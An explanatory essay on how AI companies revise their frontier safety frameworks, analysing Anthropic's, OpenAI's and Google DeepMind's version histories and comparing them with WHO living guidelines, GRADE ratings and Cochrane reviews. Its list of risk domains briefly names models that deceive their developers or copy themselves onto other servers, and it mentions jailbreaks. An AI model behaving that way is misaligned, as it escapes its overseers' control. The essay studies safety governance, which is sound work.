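# How frontier safety frameworks should be revised as new evidence arrives

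## What a frontier safety framework is and what revising it means

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes on the severe risks from its most capable models. In it, the company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and commits to certain steps if a model has them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and at least nine other companies have followed.

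Companies often revise their frontier safety frameworks. Much of the text concerns models that did not exist when the company wrote it, so parts of it turn out to be wrong or impossible to measure. But a company may also revise its framework because a promise has become burdensome. The two cases can look alike to outsiders, because in both the company may change a threshold and publish a short note saying it has learned something. Some medical bodies face a related difficulty with treatment advice and handle it with living guidelines, which are sets of recommendations that a panel can revise one at a time as soon as the relevant evidence changes.

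### What a framework contains

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of a frontier safety framework in 2023. The twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) mostly share the same structure. A company first picks its risk domains, the areas in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies add mass persuasion, models that deceive their developers, or models that copy themselves onto other servers and keep themselves running. Cohere and NVIDIA also include harms well short of catastrophe, such as unlawful discrimination.

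Within a domain, the company describes one or more capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it will strengthen its protections or reassess the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons of these types that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so someone at the company has to judge whether test results amount to significant help. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check, but how informative they are depends on the benchmark.

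Those test results come from evaluations. For biological weapons, a company might compare how well novices plan an attack with and without the model, or have experts grade the model's answers to long technical questions. Testers have to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. This is difficult, and when Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

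Safeguards are measures that lower the risk. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, since a thief who copies them gets the model without its restrictions. Others control how the model is used, through classifiers that block dangerous requests, checks on who gets access, and monitoring for misuse.

An if-then commitment connects the threshold to the safeguard. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At a Critical threshold, the promise also covers developing the model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

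OpenAI first applied the stricter rule in 2026, to a model called Astra. In early August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work involving the model (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A significant number of workloads stayed on hold until they met the new standard. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model meets the threshold: given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security holes and work out attacks on them without step-by-step human direction, even in many well-defended systems.

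So the commitment had practical effects, but the "then" had long stayed vague. As a critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the current version came out without specified responses to Critical thresholds, and OpenAI settled many of the details in the summer of 2026, when it was already training the model. Anthropic's original commitment was blunter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, a promise it withdrew in February 2026.

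### How frameworks spread, and how often companies change them

After Anthropic, OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It left out IBM and Samsung, which have published similar documents. The number may be higher now because a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

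Companies' frameworks differ in what they cover. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards on deployment, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight.

The three oldest frameworks have these versions:

| Framework | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (Sep 19) | 2.0 (Oct 15) | 2.1 (Mar 31), 2.2 (May 14) | 3.0 (Feb 24), 3.1 (Apr 2), 3.2 (Apr 29), 3.3 (May 26), 3.4 (Jul 8) |
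| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (Dec 18) | none | 2 (Apr 15) | none found |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | none | 1.0 (May 17) | 2.0 (Feb 4), 3.0 (Sep 22) | 3.1 (Apr 17) |

Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic (2026) last updated its list of versions, on December 2. Google DeepMind listed version 3.1 as its newest as of July. The date of OpenAI's first version comes from AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again, but two weeks later it still judged Astra under the April 2025 text, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as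 the foundation and this document as an application of it.

The number of versions is a poor measure of how much a framework has changed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is a complete rewrite, while version 3.2 changes three provisions on oversight.

### Four kinds of revision

It helps to sort revisions by how they affect the company's obligations. Anthropic's changelog, a dated list of changes kept since the first version of its framework, contains examples of every kind.

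- **Tightening** makes a commitment more demanding. In version 3.2 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.
- **Loosening** makes a commitment less demanding. Version 2.2 narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model.
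- **Clarifying** makes the meaning plainer and leaves the obligation where it was. In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require a pause. It had that freedom before.
- **Restructuring** changes how the parts fit together. "AI Safety Level" used to refer both to a class of models and to a set of safeguards. From version 2.0 it referred only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when they applied.

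Real edits often fit under several of these headings. Version 3.1 also changed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 had referred to AI compressing two years of past progress into one. Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning. These are different because, as the current policy notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its pace. A model could therefore make every researcher at the company twice as productive and still fall short of the threshold.

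This was a clarification for anyone who had always read the sentence as Anthropic did, but a loosening for anyone who had read it the other way, because for them the threshold went up. Anthropic's website said that neither of the two updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the substance of the policy. The changelog repeated this but added that the new threshold wording involved "some substantive changes" to match its underlying intent. There is no sign of bad faith in this. The label depends on what one takes the old text to have meant, and the company that wrote the text also chooses the label.

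A more reliable way to classify an edit is to imagine a particular model and compare what the framework required of the company before the change with what it requires afterwards. If the requirements differ for some plausible model, the edit was more than a clarification. This takes work, and a large rewrite needs many such comparisons, which may well show that the requirements became stricter in some cases and looser in others.

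OpenAI's 2025 revision, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), restructured the framework by cutting its scale to two capability levels and sorting risks into "tracked" categories, where the company has mature tests, and "research" categories, where it does not yet. It also tightened the framework by adding reports on how OpenAI designs safeguards and verifies that they work. It loosened the framework by removing persuasion, which OpenAI chose to handle through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Whether people ended up less protected depends on how well those measures work.

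Even the simplification had a drawback. The old scale ran from Low through Medium and High to Critical. A critic argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower two levels had helped people think about how capable different models were. Those levels arguably restricted nothing, since OpenAI was willing to release Medium-risk models anyway. On this view, OpenAI dropped no restriction but gave up a way of seeing a model approach one, a loss that a count of kept and dropped promises would miss.

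### Stagnation and quiet weakening

Revision can go wrong in two ways. One is stagnation, which means keeping a threshold or rule after evidence has shown it to be wrong, unmeasurable or outdated. The other is quiet weakening, which means making a commitment less demanding without saying so plainly or without giving evidence to justify it.

A rule is not stagnant just because it is old. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says that most of OpenAI's framework dates back to 2023. That somewhat understates the 2025 rewrite, but the Critical level does date from the first version, and it still worked when Astra came along. Better evidence of stagnation is OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. By then the company had changed its monitoring and security without updating the published text, which leaves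 outsiders with an outdated account of what it has promised.

Developers sometimes loosen their frameworks openly. When Anthropic excluded insiders from the threats its security standard covers, it said so and gave two reasons. The threat it had in mind at that level involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way around the model's restrictions) than from theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. It is less clear whether an argument like this, without published data, is enough to justify the change.

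Protecting against one failure tends to make the other more likely. Detailed rules and formal approval for every edit make a framework hard to weaken, but also hard to fix. Anthropic ran into this problem in its framework's first year. Version 1.0 required a full round of evaluations every three months, and the company found that this schedule pushed its teams to test often when they could have been testing better. It also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with ones it considered stronger, which on one reading breached the policy because the company had not amended the text first. Rigid rules may also lead a company to promise less if it expects never to be able to take a promise back.

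A company can also write its framework flexibly so that the text does not go out of date. In version 2.0, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and replaced several specific requirements with general ones. One of the requirements it replaced was a sixfold safety buffer, a margin of further scaling meant to separate the model under test from the threshold. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large such a buffer should be, and asked instead for informal estimates of how future models would perform. If it was right about the science, keeping the old rule would have been stagnation. But outsiders can hardly check whether an informal estimate is good, whereas they can, at least in principle, check whether a company left a sixfold buffer. Even a well-founded revision can therefore make later weakening harder to detect, because it removes a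 fixed requirement against which to measure later changes.

A company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, which is also when the threshold starts to cost money. If it revises the threshold early, it has little evidence to go on, but if it waits, the people making the revision will have a strong interest in the outcome. A framework could let a company add protections quickly but require it to justify removing them. This seems sensible, but someone would still have to decide which rule applies when a single edit both adds and removes protections.

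### What companies promise about updates

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some provision for updates. METR quotes Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, both since replaced, but no later edition of the comparison covers all twelve.

None of the companies promises to keep its framework unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the phrase "living document". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, Holden Karnofsky pointed out that the company could always revise its policy and had said so. But he conceded that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself not to change course later.

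Five companies set an interval. Microsoft promises to discuss explicitly every six months how its framework may need to improve. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon set a maximum interval of one year, and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, commits to an annual external review. The other seven set no interval in the passages METR quotes. For example, Meta expects to update its framework "in the future", and NVIDIA promises regular review without giving an interval.

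The companies have made different commitments about revising their frameworks. Google DeepMind undertook to update its framework at least once a year, and its consecutive versions are no more than nine months apart. OpenAI undertook to "review and potentially update" its own, which it can do without changing the text, so the long gap after April 2025 is not a breach if a review took place. Anthropic has revised its policy more often than either but set no interval for doing so. It instead set out who proposes and who approves a change, and promised to publish the new version and log the differences. In version 2.2 it promised to publish a new text before it took effect, and in version 3.4 it promises to do so on or before the effective date.

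Few of the clauses address whether revisions could tighten or loosen a framework. G42 plans for tightening by committing to define a more advanced threshold, with stronger protections, whenever a model reaches an existing one. Microsoft says better science may add requirements or remove the need for existing ones. Magic, a company that builds coding models, comes closest to naming the evidence that would justify loosening. It says it may raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that models beyond the current threshold can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk, but it doesn't say how much evidence would be enough. Its board must approve the change with input from outside security and safety advisers.

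## How living guidelines are kept up to date in medicine

Most AI companies promise to update their frameworks but explain little about how new findings will lead to revisions. Medical guideline panels have worked out a procedure for this. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations on diagnosis or treatment. Each recommendation should rest on a systematic review, in which researchers search for every study on a question, judge the studies' quality and, where they can, combine the results.

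Systematic reviews go out of date quickly. In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) used research on brain and spinal injuries to estimate that a study typically appears in a review 2.5 to 6.5 years after publication. They also cited an estimate that 23% of reviews not updated for two years miss evidence that would substantially change their conclusions. They proposed living systematic reviews, which reviewers keep online and revise as new studies appear.

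The usual way to keep a guideline current was to revise all of it every few years. Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues (2017), in *Living systematic reviews*, pointed out that this leaves some recommendations out of date for long periods and wastes effort on others whose evidence has not changed. Their definition of a living guideline therefore makes the individual recommendation the unit of updating. Holger Schünemann, who helped write that definition, has since called it too simple, and in conference slides (Schünemann, 2023) he asked what counts as an update and which evidence should prompt one. The steps below show how guideline groups have tried to answer these questions in practice.

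### Choosing questions and finding studies

Constant monitoring is expensive, so a guideline group first decides which questions warrant it. Akl and colleagues used three criteria, similar to those *Living systematic review* (Elliott, Synnot and colleagues, 2017) proposed for reviews. The recommendation should matter to the people who use the guideline, new evidence should have a reasonable chance of changing it, and researchers should be running studies that will report soon. Recommendations can also depend on each other. If advice on a treatment assumes that doctors will run a particular test, the recommendations on the test and the treatment both need living status, because a change to the first may require a change to the second.

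Few topics meet all three criteria. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* describes a survey in which 33 members of the group behind Australia's stroke guidelines submitted 57 assessments of topics they had worked on. Members judged that the topic met every criterion in only nine assessments, but they favored continuing to update it in 49. They called for monthly searches in three, and in most they preferred to search every three months to a year. They seem to have wanted regular updates more than fast ones, though they may have been attached to their own topics.

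How often a team searches for new studies depends on how fast the field moves. Australia's COVID-19 guideline team searched every day and produced over 130 updates of more than 200 recommendations in three years, according to *Living methods for living guidelines* (White, Turner and colleagues, 2024). Teams must then screen the results for relevant studies. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which screening involved 3 to 300 records a month and took an author between five minutes and 32 hours. Software can do some of this work. In one study, the language model GPT-4o kept every paper that human reviewers eventually included, and in simulation it cut the screening load by 65% to 85%. But a single search can miss relevant studies. When three groups pooled their searches for trials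 of long COVID treatments, only about a quarter of the trials appeared in all three searches.

The team then extracts the new studies' results and recalculates the pooled estimate, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. Testing the data again after every study makes chance findings more likely, but statisticians can correct for this.

Elliott and colleagues suggested matching the scrutiny of an update to its size. If a search finds nothing new, the review team only changes the date of the last search. If new studies barely change the estimate, an editor checks the revision. If they significantly change the estimate or the conclusions, the revision goes through a quick but full peer review. An AI company could publish the date of its last search with almost no effort. OpenAI has promised a yearly review, and a dated note saying it had looked at the evidence and found no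 reason for a change would show whether it had kept that promise.

### Rating the evidence

A pooled estimate can be precise and still be wrong, so the panel needs to know how far to trust it. Many guideline groups, including the World Health Organization (WHO), use a system called GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It has four levels of certainty, and WHO matches its wording to them:

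- **High:** the true effect is very likely close to the estimate. A drug "reduces" deaths.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. The drug "probably reduces" deaths.
- **Low:** the true effect may well be substantially different. The drug "may reduce" deaths.
- **Very low:** the estimate is little better than a guess, and the effect is "uncertain".

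Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have flaws that could bias them, if their results disagree, if they concern different patients or outcomes from the ones in question (indirectness), if they are too small to give a precise answer (imprecision), or if unfavorable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence when the effect is very large, when it grows with the dose, or when the likely biases would have hidden an effect rather than created one.

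WHO rates the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome. WHO (2021) pooled 16 trials of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin, with 2,407 participants, and rated the evidence on deaths as very low certainty because many of the trials had a serious risk of bias and very few patients had died. *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (WHO, 2021) reports with moderate certainty that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine does not reduce deaths. The best estimate was 10 more deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 5 fewer to 28 more. Giving the result as a number of deaths shows doctors how large a benefit is still plausible.

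These ratings involve judgment. Natarajan and colleagues describe a living review of psoriasis treatments that switched to a revised tool for assessing bias. In the analysis of serious side effects, 60% of the trials changed category, although the trials themselves had not changed.

### From a rating to a recommendation

A panel of doctors, researchers and patients then decides what to recommend. Recruiting a panel takes a long time, so Akl and colleagues advise keeping one whose members have agreed to meet at short notice. WHO's panel on the antiviral drug remdesivir had 28 members, including four people who had survived COVID-19. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Rochwerg, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the members set their voting rule before the discussion began. If they could not reach consensus, a simple majority would decide whether to recommend for or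 against the drug, but a strong recommendation would need 80% of the vote.

A panel makes a strong recommendation when it thinks almost all well-informed patients would make the same choice, and a conditional (or weak) one when it expects most to agree but a sizable minority to choose differently. The strength of a recommendation depends on the certainty of the evidence, but also on side effects, cost, convenience and how much patients' preferences vary. In the November 2023 version of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), the panel had high certainty that the antiviral pill nirmatrelvir/ritonavir achieves an important reduction in hospital admissions among patients at moderate risk. It still made only a conditional recommendation, because it was unsure how high these patients' risk was and how much they would value the reduction.

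Once the panel has decided, the group publishes a new version. The GRADE Working Group (2020) recommends an online platform that links to archived versions and sends new ones to the tools doctors use at the bedside. WHO dates each recommendation separately, so readers can see how old each one is. It also lists what triggered each new version. The Australian team wrote a "Methods Brief" whenever it needed to change its methods.

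Living status should eventually end. Akl and colleagues would return a recommendation to ordinary updating once it no longer meets one of their three criteria. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* describes a plan to stop updating when the review's estimates were stable and unlikely to change, or when the question no longer mattered. The medical journal *The BMJ* allows a living review to run for two years before the editors and authors reconsider whether to continue it. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022) expires two years after publication unless WHO updates it first.

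### Remdesivir: one recommendation and its three revisions

WHO sorts COVID-19 into three degrees of severity. Patients with critical illness need life support such as a ventilator, those with severe illness have signs such as low blood oxygen or serious trouble breathing, and everyone else counts as non-severe. The panel's advice on remdesivir changed as follows:

| Date | Patients | Recommendation | Main reason |
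|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 20, 2020 | Hospitalized, any severity | Conditional, against | Four trials gave no good evidence of benefit |
| Apr 22, 2022 | Non-severe, highest risk of hospitalization | Conditional, for | Five trials with new data |
| Sep 16, 2022 | Severe | Conditional, for | New data made an earlier hint of benefit credible |
| Sep 16, 2022 | Critical | Conditional, against | The same analysis showed no benefit |
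| Nov 10, 2023 | Non-severe, moderate risk | Conditional, against | Burden of infusions, and an easier alternative |
| Nov 10, 2023 | Non-severe, low risk | Strong, against | Negligible benefit |

The first recommendation came five weeks after researchers posted the results of SOLIDARITY, a large WHO trial that assigned 2,750 patients to remdesivir. Rochwerg and colleagues pooled it with three other trials, 7,333 patients in total, and the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for every outcome. The panel stressed that this did not prove the drug useless, but thought the burden should be on showing that a new drug works, particularly an expensive one. There was some sign that patients who were not critically ill might benefit, but the panel did not find it credible enough to act on, partly because nobody had predicted which group would do better.

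On March 3, 2022, seven weeks before the recommendation changed, *The BMJ* announced that it was under review because of new trial data (World Federation of Neurology, 2022). Doctors could therefore keep following the recommendation while knowing that it might change.

The April revision drew on five trials with 2,700 patients. Its new advice on remdesivir was for people whom doctors hoped to keep out of the hospital, while the 2020 guideline applied to patients already there. For most of the people it covered, the panel was therefore adding advice rather than reversing it, although The BMJ's *WHO strongly recommends antiviral drug for patients with mild covid-19* presents the revision as an update of earlier advice against using remdesivir in anyone.

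The panel reversed itself in September. New trial data strengthened the pattern it had set aside in 2020, and using a formal checklist, it now rated the difference in the drug's effect between severe and critical patients as moderately credible. The earlier decision is hard to fault on the evidence available then, since patterns that researchers notice only afterwards are often due to chance. Still, the caution may have done harm, because for almost two years the guideline advised against a drug that may prevent some deaths in severely ill patients.

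The record of this reversal is somewhat untidy. WHO rated the evidence on deaths as moderate in its 2022 summary, but a year later Agarwal and colleagues rated it as low for severely ill patients, though the recommendation had not changed in between. Their status note for these patients also gives November 2020 as the original date without mentioning that the advice was then the opposite. Readers have to open the archived version to learn that.

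The panel made the last revision because it had changed its view of how large a benefit was worthwhile. It had originally required a drug to lower the risk of hospitalization by six percentage points, and in 2023 it reduced this to 1.5. The panel said it did so because hospitalization had become rarer, more drugs were available and their safety was better known. Both numbers were its own judgment, since it had no evidence of what patients considered important.

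The old requirement had clearly become outdated. The panel now put even high-risk patients' chance of hospitalization at 6%, so a drug could have met the old requirement only by preventing every admission. Lowering it could look like a favor to drug makers, but the change didn't help remdesivir much. The panel thought the drug probably achieves an important reduction for patients at moderate risk, but still suggested not using it for them, because it takes three days of infusions and most of these patients could take a pill instead.

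Other panels looked at similar evidence and reached different conclusions. The German guideline in *Key summary of German national treatment guidance for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* also drew on four trials, including SOLIDARITY. It rated the evidence on deaths as moderate and made no recommendation for or against remdesivir for patients who needed oxygen but not a ventilator. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health recommended the drug in February 2021 for hospitalized patients who needed a little extra oxygen, according to *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19*. The Brazilian panel behind *The II Brazilian Guidelines for the pharmacological treatment of patients hospitalized* noted that among patients on low-flow oxygen, the death rate with the drug was 13% lower in one trial and 70% lower in another. It still advised against routine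 use, citing the high cost and uncertainty about the size of the benefit. Panels that use the same method can still reach different answers, but the shared method makes it easier to find the step at which they disagreed.

### Why so many living reviews lapsed

Living reviews can fall out of date. Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, asks its living review teams to monitor research continually and include important new evidence immediately. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 living reviews on COVID-19 that Cochrane had published by June 2023. Thirteen had received no updates, eight had received one, and only four had received more than one. The teams behind six reviews had planned to update them every four to six months, and one did so. The 16 reviews of treatment or prevention still in living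 mode had taken into account 118 relevant trials but not another 119.

Cochrane nevertheless did better than others. De Silva and colleagues cite a survey of 64 COVID-19 living reviews in which the share with any update was about half Cochrane's, and another of 213 living reviews on all topics in which it was 38%. Ordinary reviews are no better. According to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, authors never updated 63% of Cochrane's reviews of treatments and other interventions, though the longer period makes the comparison rough. Natarajan and colleagues describe a survey of 76 living reviews in which 42% of those with a schedule had gone more than three times their planned interval without an update. None of the 76 carried a notice that it had been retired.

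De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors who had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews. Their commitment had faded as the pandemic eased and normal work resumed. Some had lost their funding, and others were tired of screening many poor studies that added nothing to what they could tell doctors. Cochrane's editing also slowed. It published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Nearly all of the 49 missing trials that predated the latest version of a review had come out while that version was waiting for publication.

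Most of the authors thought that their conclusions still held. They may have been right, since many had planned to publish an update only when new evidence changed the conclusions. Six of the 12 reviews with updates reported changed conclusions in the latest version, but authors are more likely to update a review when they expect its conclusions to change. When a review has not been updated, readers cannot tell whether its authors are still looking for new evidence and have found nothing important, or have stopped looking. De Silva and colleagues call reviews "zombie" reviews when their authors have stopped looking. Only one team, working on nirmatrelvir/ritonavir, let readers follow what it had found since publication, through a public spreadsheet.

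None of these authors had an obvious interest in letting a review become outdated, which suggests that a safety framework could fall out of date even at a company that isn't trying to avoid its commitments. Money and staff probably help keep a review current. The Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, as the review grew from 44 studies to 924 trials. AI companies have the money for that kind of work, but their safety staff also have other urgent work.

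### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

WHO ran the SOLIDARITY trial, which tested remdesivir, but did not sell the drug, and it found no relevant conflicts of interest among its panel members. AI companies, by contrast, produce much of the evidence about their own models. A company often builds the model, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its framework needs to change.

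Medical guideline panels also depend on companies for evidence. In November 2020, Medical Xpress' *WHO Guideline Development Group advises against use of remdesivir for COVID-19* (2020) noted that the drug could not be fully understood until the manufacturer's clinical study reports were available. Three years later, WHO's panel still could not carry out some planned analyses of patients with non-severe illness, because nobody had published the data or shared them with the panel. But researchers had publicly registered thousands of COVID-19 trials, so a panel could at least see which results were missing. Outsiders generally have no such list for AI evaluations, so if a company reports nothing about a risk, they may not know whether it got a bad result or never ran the test.

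Another difference is that AI models keep changing. Remdesivir was the same molecule in 2023 as in 2020, so reviewers could pool trials from different years. AI companies replace their models within months, so reviewers cannot pool evaluations of successive models as if they all tested the same one.

The closest medical parallel is WHO's reversal on sotrovimab, an antibody that attaches to the virus's spike protein. WHO recommended it conditionally in January 2022 and strongly advised against it that September, because laboratory tests showed that it worked much less well against new variants. The panel had found no mistake in the original trials. Remdesivir acts on a part of the virus that had stayed stable, so its older trials still counted. The panel could distinguish the two cases because it knew how each drug works.

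AI researchers know much less about which results carry over from one model to the next. If a model can do something dangerous, a more capable successor probably can too, but a finding that a model cannot do it may not hold for the next release. The standards of evidence used in the sotrovimab decision might transfer well to AI. The panel accepted laboratory tests as sufficient grounds for withdrawing its support, but it would not recommend a new antibody without clinical trials. This supports making it easier for a company to add protections than to remove them. WHO had an easier choice, though, because doctors had other drugs to use, while an AI company that restricts a model may have nothing to sell in its place.

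No trial can count AI catastrophes, and this is the hardest difference from medicine to work around. The SOLIDARITY trial could compare deaths among thousands of patients, but Rochwerg and colleagues warned that even large trials miss rare harms. A catastrophe that has never happened has no measured rate, and nobody could ethically run an experiment to measure it. Companies therefore measure substitutes, such as how well novices plan an attack with a model's help. WHO's panel considers substitute outcomes useful for choosing which treatments to test but useless for confirming that a treatment works.

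Under GRADE, reviewers would mark this evidence down for indirectness, and often for imprecision. Nearly all the evidence on catastrophic risk from AI would then be rated low or very low certainty. Those ratings may be accurate, but they would do little to help a company tell a careful evaluation from a careless one. A rating system for frameworks would therefore need finer distinctions at the bottom of the scale.

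The meaning of a strong recommendation is also hard to apply to frontier safety frameworks. A WHO panel asks what almost all informed patients would choose, and the patient who takes a drug also bears most of its side effects. But many of the people a misused AI model could harm never chose to use it, so a company can't decide how much risk is acceptable by asking what its customers would want.

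## What sets off a revision

An update trigger is an event, date or finding that obliges the owner of a document to consider revising it. WHO's panel, for example, reopened its advice on remdesivir when new trial results came out. For a safety framework, companies can choose from six main kinds of trigger: a calendar date, a new finding, a model nearing a capability threshold, an upgrade of safeguards, an incident, and a rival's conduct. After considering a revision, the company may decide to leave the text alone, and often that will be right.

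OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets new laws, covers most of the six. OpenAI promises to assess it at least every 12 months, counted from the dates the Californian and European rules took effect. Its lawyers also consider changes in the law, model capabilities and available safeguards, as well as incidents elsewhere in the industry and new best practice. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the thresholds OpenAI set for itself, is vaguer. There, OpenAI promises to review the risks it tracks "periodically or when we learn significant new information".

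### Calendar dates

A fixed date sets off a revision even when nobody has noticed a problem or nobody wants to admit one. The right interval between revisions depends on how fast the document goes out of date, which medical researchers have measured for their own guidance.

Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, checked 17 guidelines still in circulation from a US government agency. They searched for new evidence and asked members of the original panels whether the advice still held. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid. The researchers could not reach a conclusion on the last. They estimated that a tenth of such guidelines are out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8, and they recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

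Systematic reviews go out of date at widely varying rates. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews and looked for new evidence important enough to call for an update. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 15% needed an update within a year, including 7% that were already outdated on the day they came out because important studies had appeared before publication. A three-year update schedule would have left nearly a quarter of these reviews outdated for at least a year.

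The same problem is worse for AI. If a measure of capability doubles every d months and a company reviews its framework every T months, the measure can grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews. One such measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need for them. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. Its first estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

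| Time between reviews | Growth if the measure doubles every 4.3 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 6.9 times | 3.3 times |

A company can also use the formula to work out how often to review its framework. If it will accept growth by a factor of g between reviews, it needs a review every d × log₂(g) months. At the faster rate, it needs a review every 4.3 months to keep growth to a doubling, or every 2.5 months to keep it to 50%. If a yearly review takes three months to produce a new text, the old one stays in force for 15 months, during which the measure can grow elevenfold.

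OpenAI's framework was almost 16 months old when the company found that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level. Over that period, time horizons would have grown nearly fivefold at METR's slower rate and nearly thirteenfold at its faster rate.

These figures don't measure how much more dangerous models became. METR's measure covers software tasks, and OpenAI describes its thresholds in words that can't be placed on METR's scale. A longer time horizon also doesn't make every rule outdated, such as one about who approves a release. Still, a yearly review looks far too slow to be a company's main way of keeping its framework current. Reviewing everything every few weeks has drawbacks too, as Anthropic found with its quarterly evaluations.

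### Findings and thresholds

A company can instead promise to act when it learns something new. This can happen at any time, but someone has to decide which findings qualify. OpenAI does not define "significant new information". Shojania and colleagues needed a more precise definition because they were counting reviews that needed updating. They included a review if new studies changed whether a main result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or gave doctors some other reason to decide differently, such as a newly discovered harm.

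*When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) describes how to decide whether a review needs updating. Reviewers first ask whether the review is worth keeping current, which depends on whether the question still matters, whether people use the review and whether its methods were sound. If so, they look for new studies, new methods and other new information. They then judge whether any of this would change the review's findings, conclusions or credibility, and update only if it would. Credibility matters because a review can reach the right answer by a method that readers no longer trust.

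An AI company could apply these steps to one threshold at a time. It would ask whether the threshold still describes a serious risk, whether there are new test results or better tests, and whether these would change what the company must do or how far outsiders can rely on the text. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity would probably have qualified for an update by February 2026. OpenAI says that month it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level just below Critical. The Critical threshold still mattered, the new model was evidence that AI was getting closer to it, and the framework did not yet specify the safeguards a Critical model would need.

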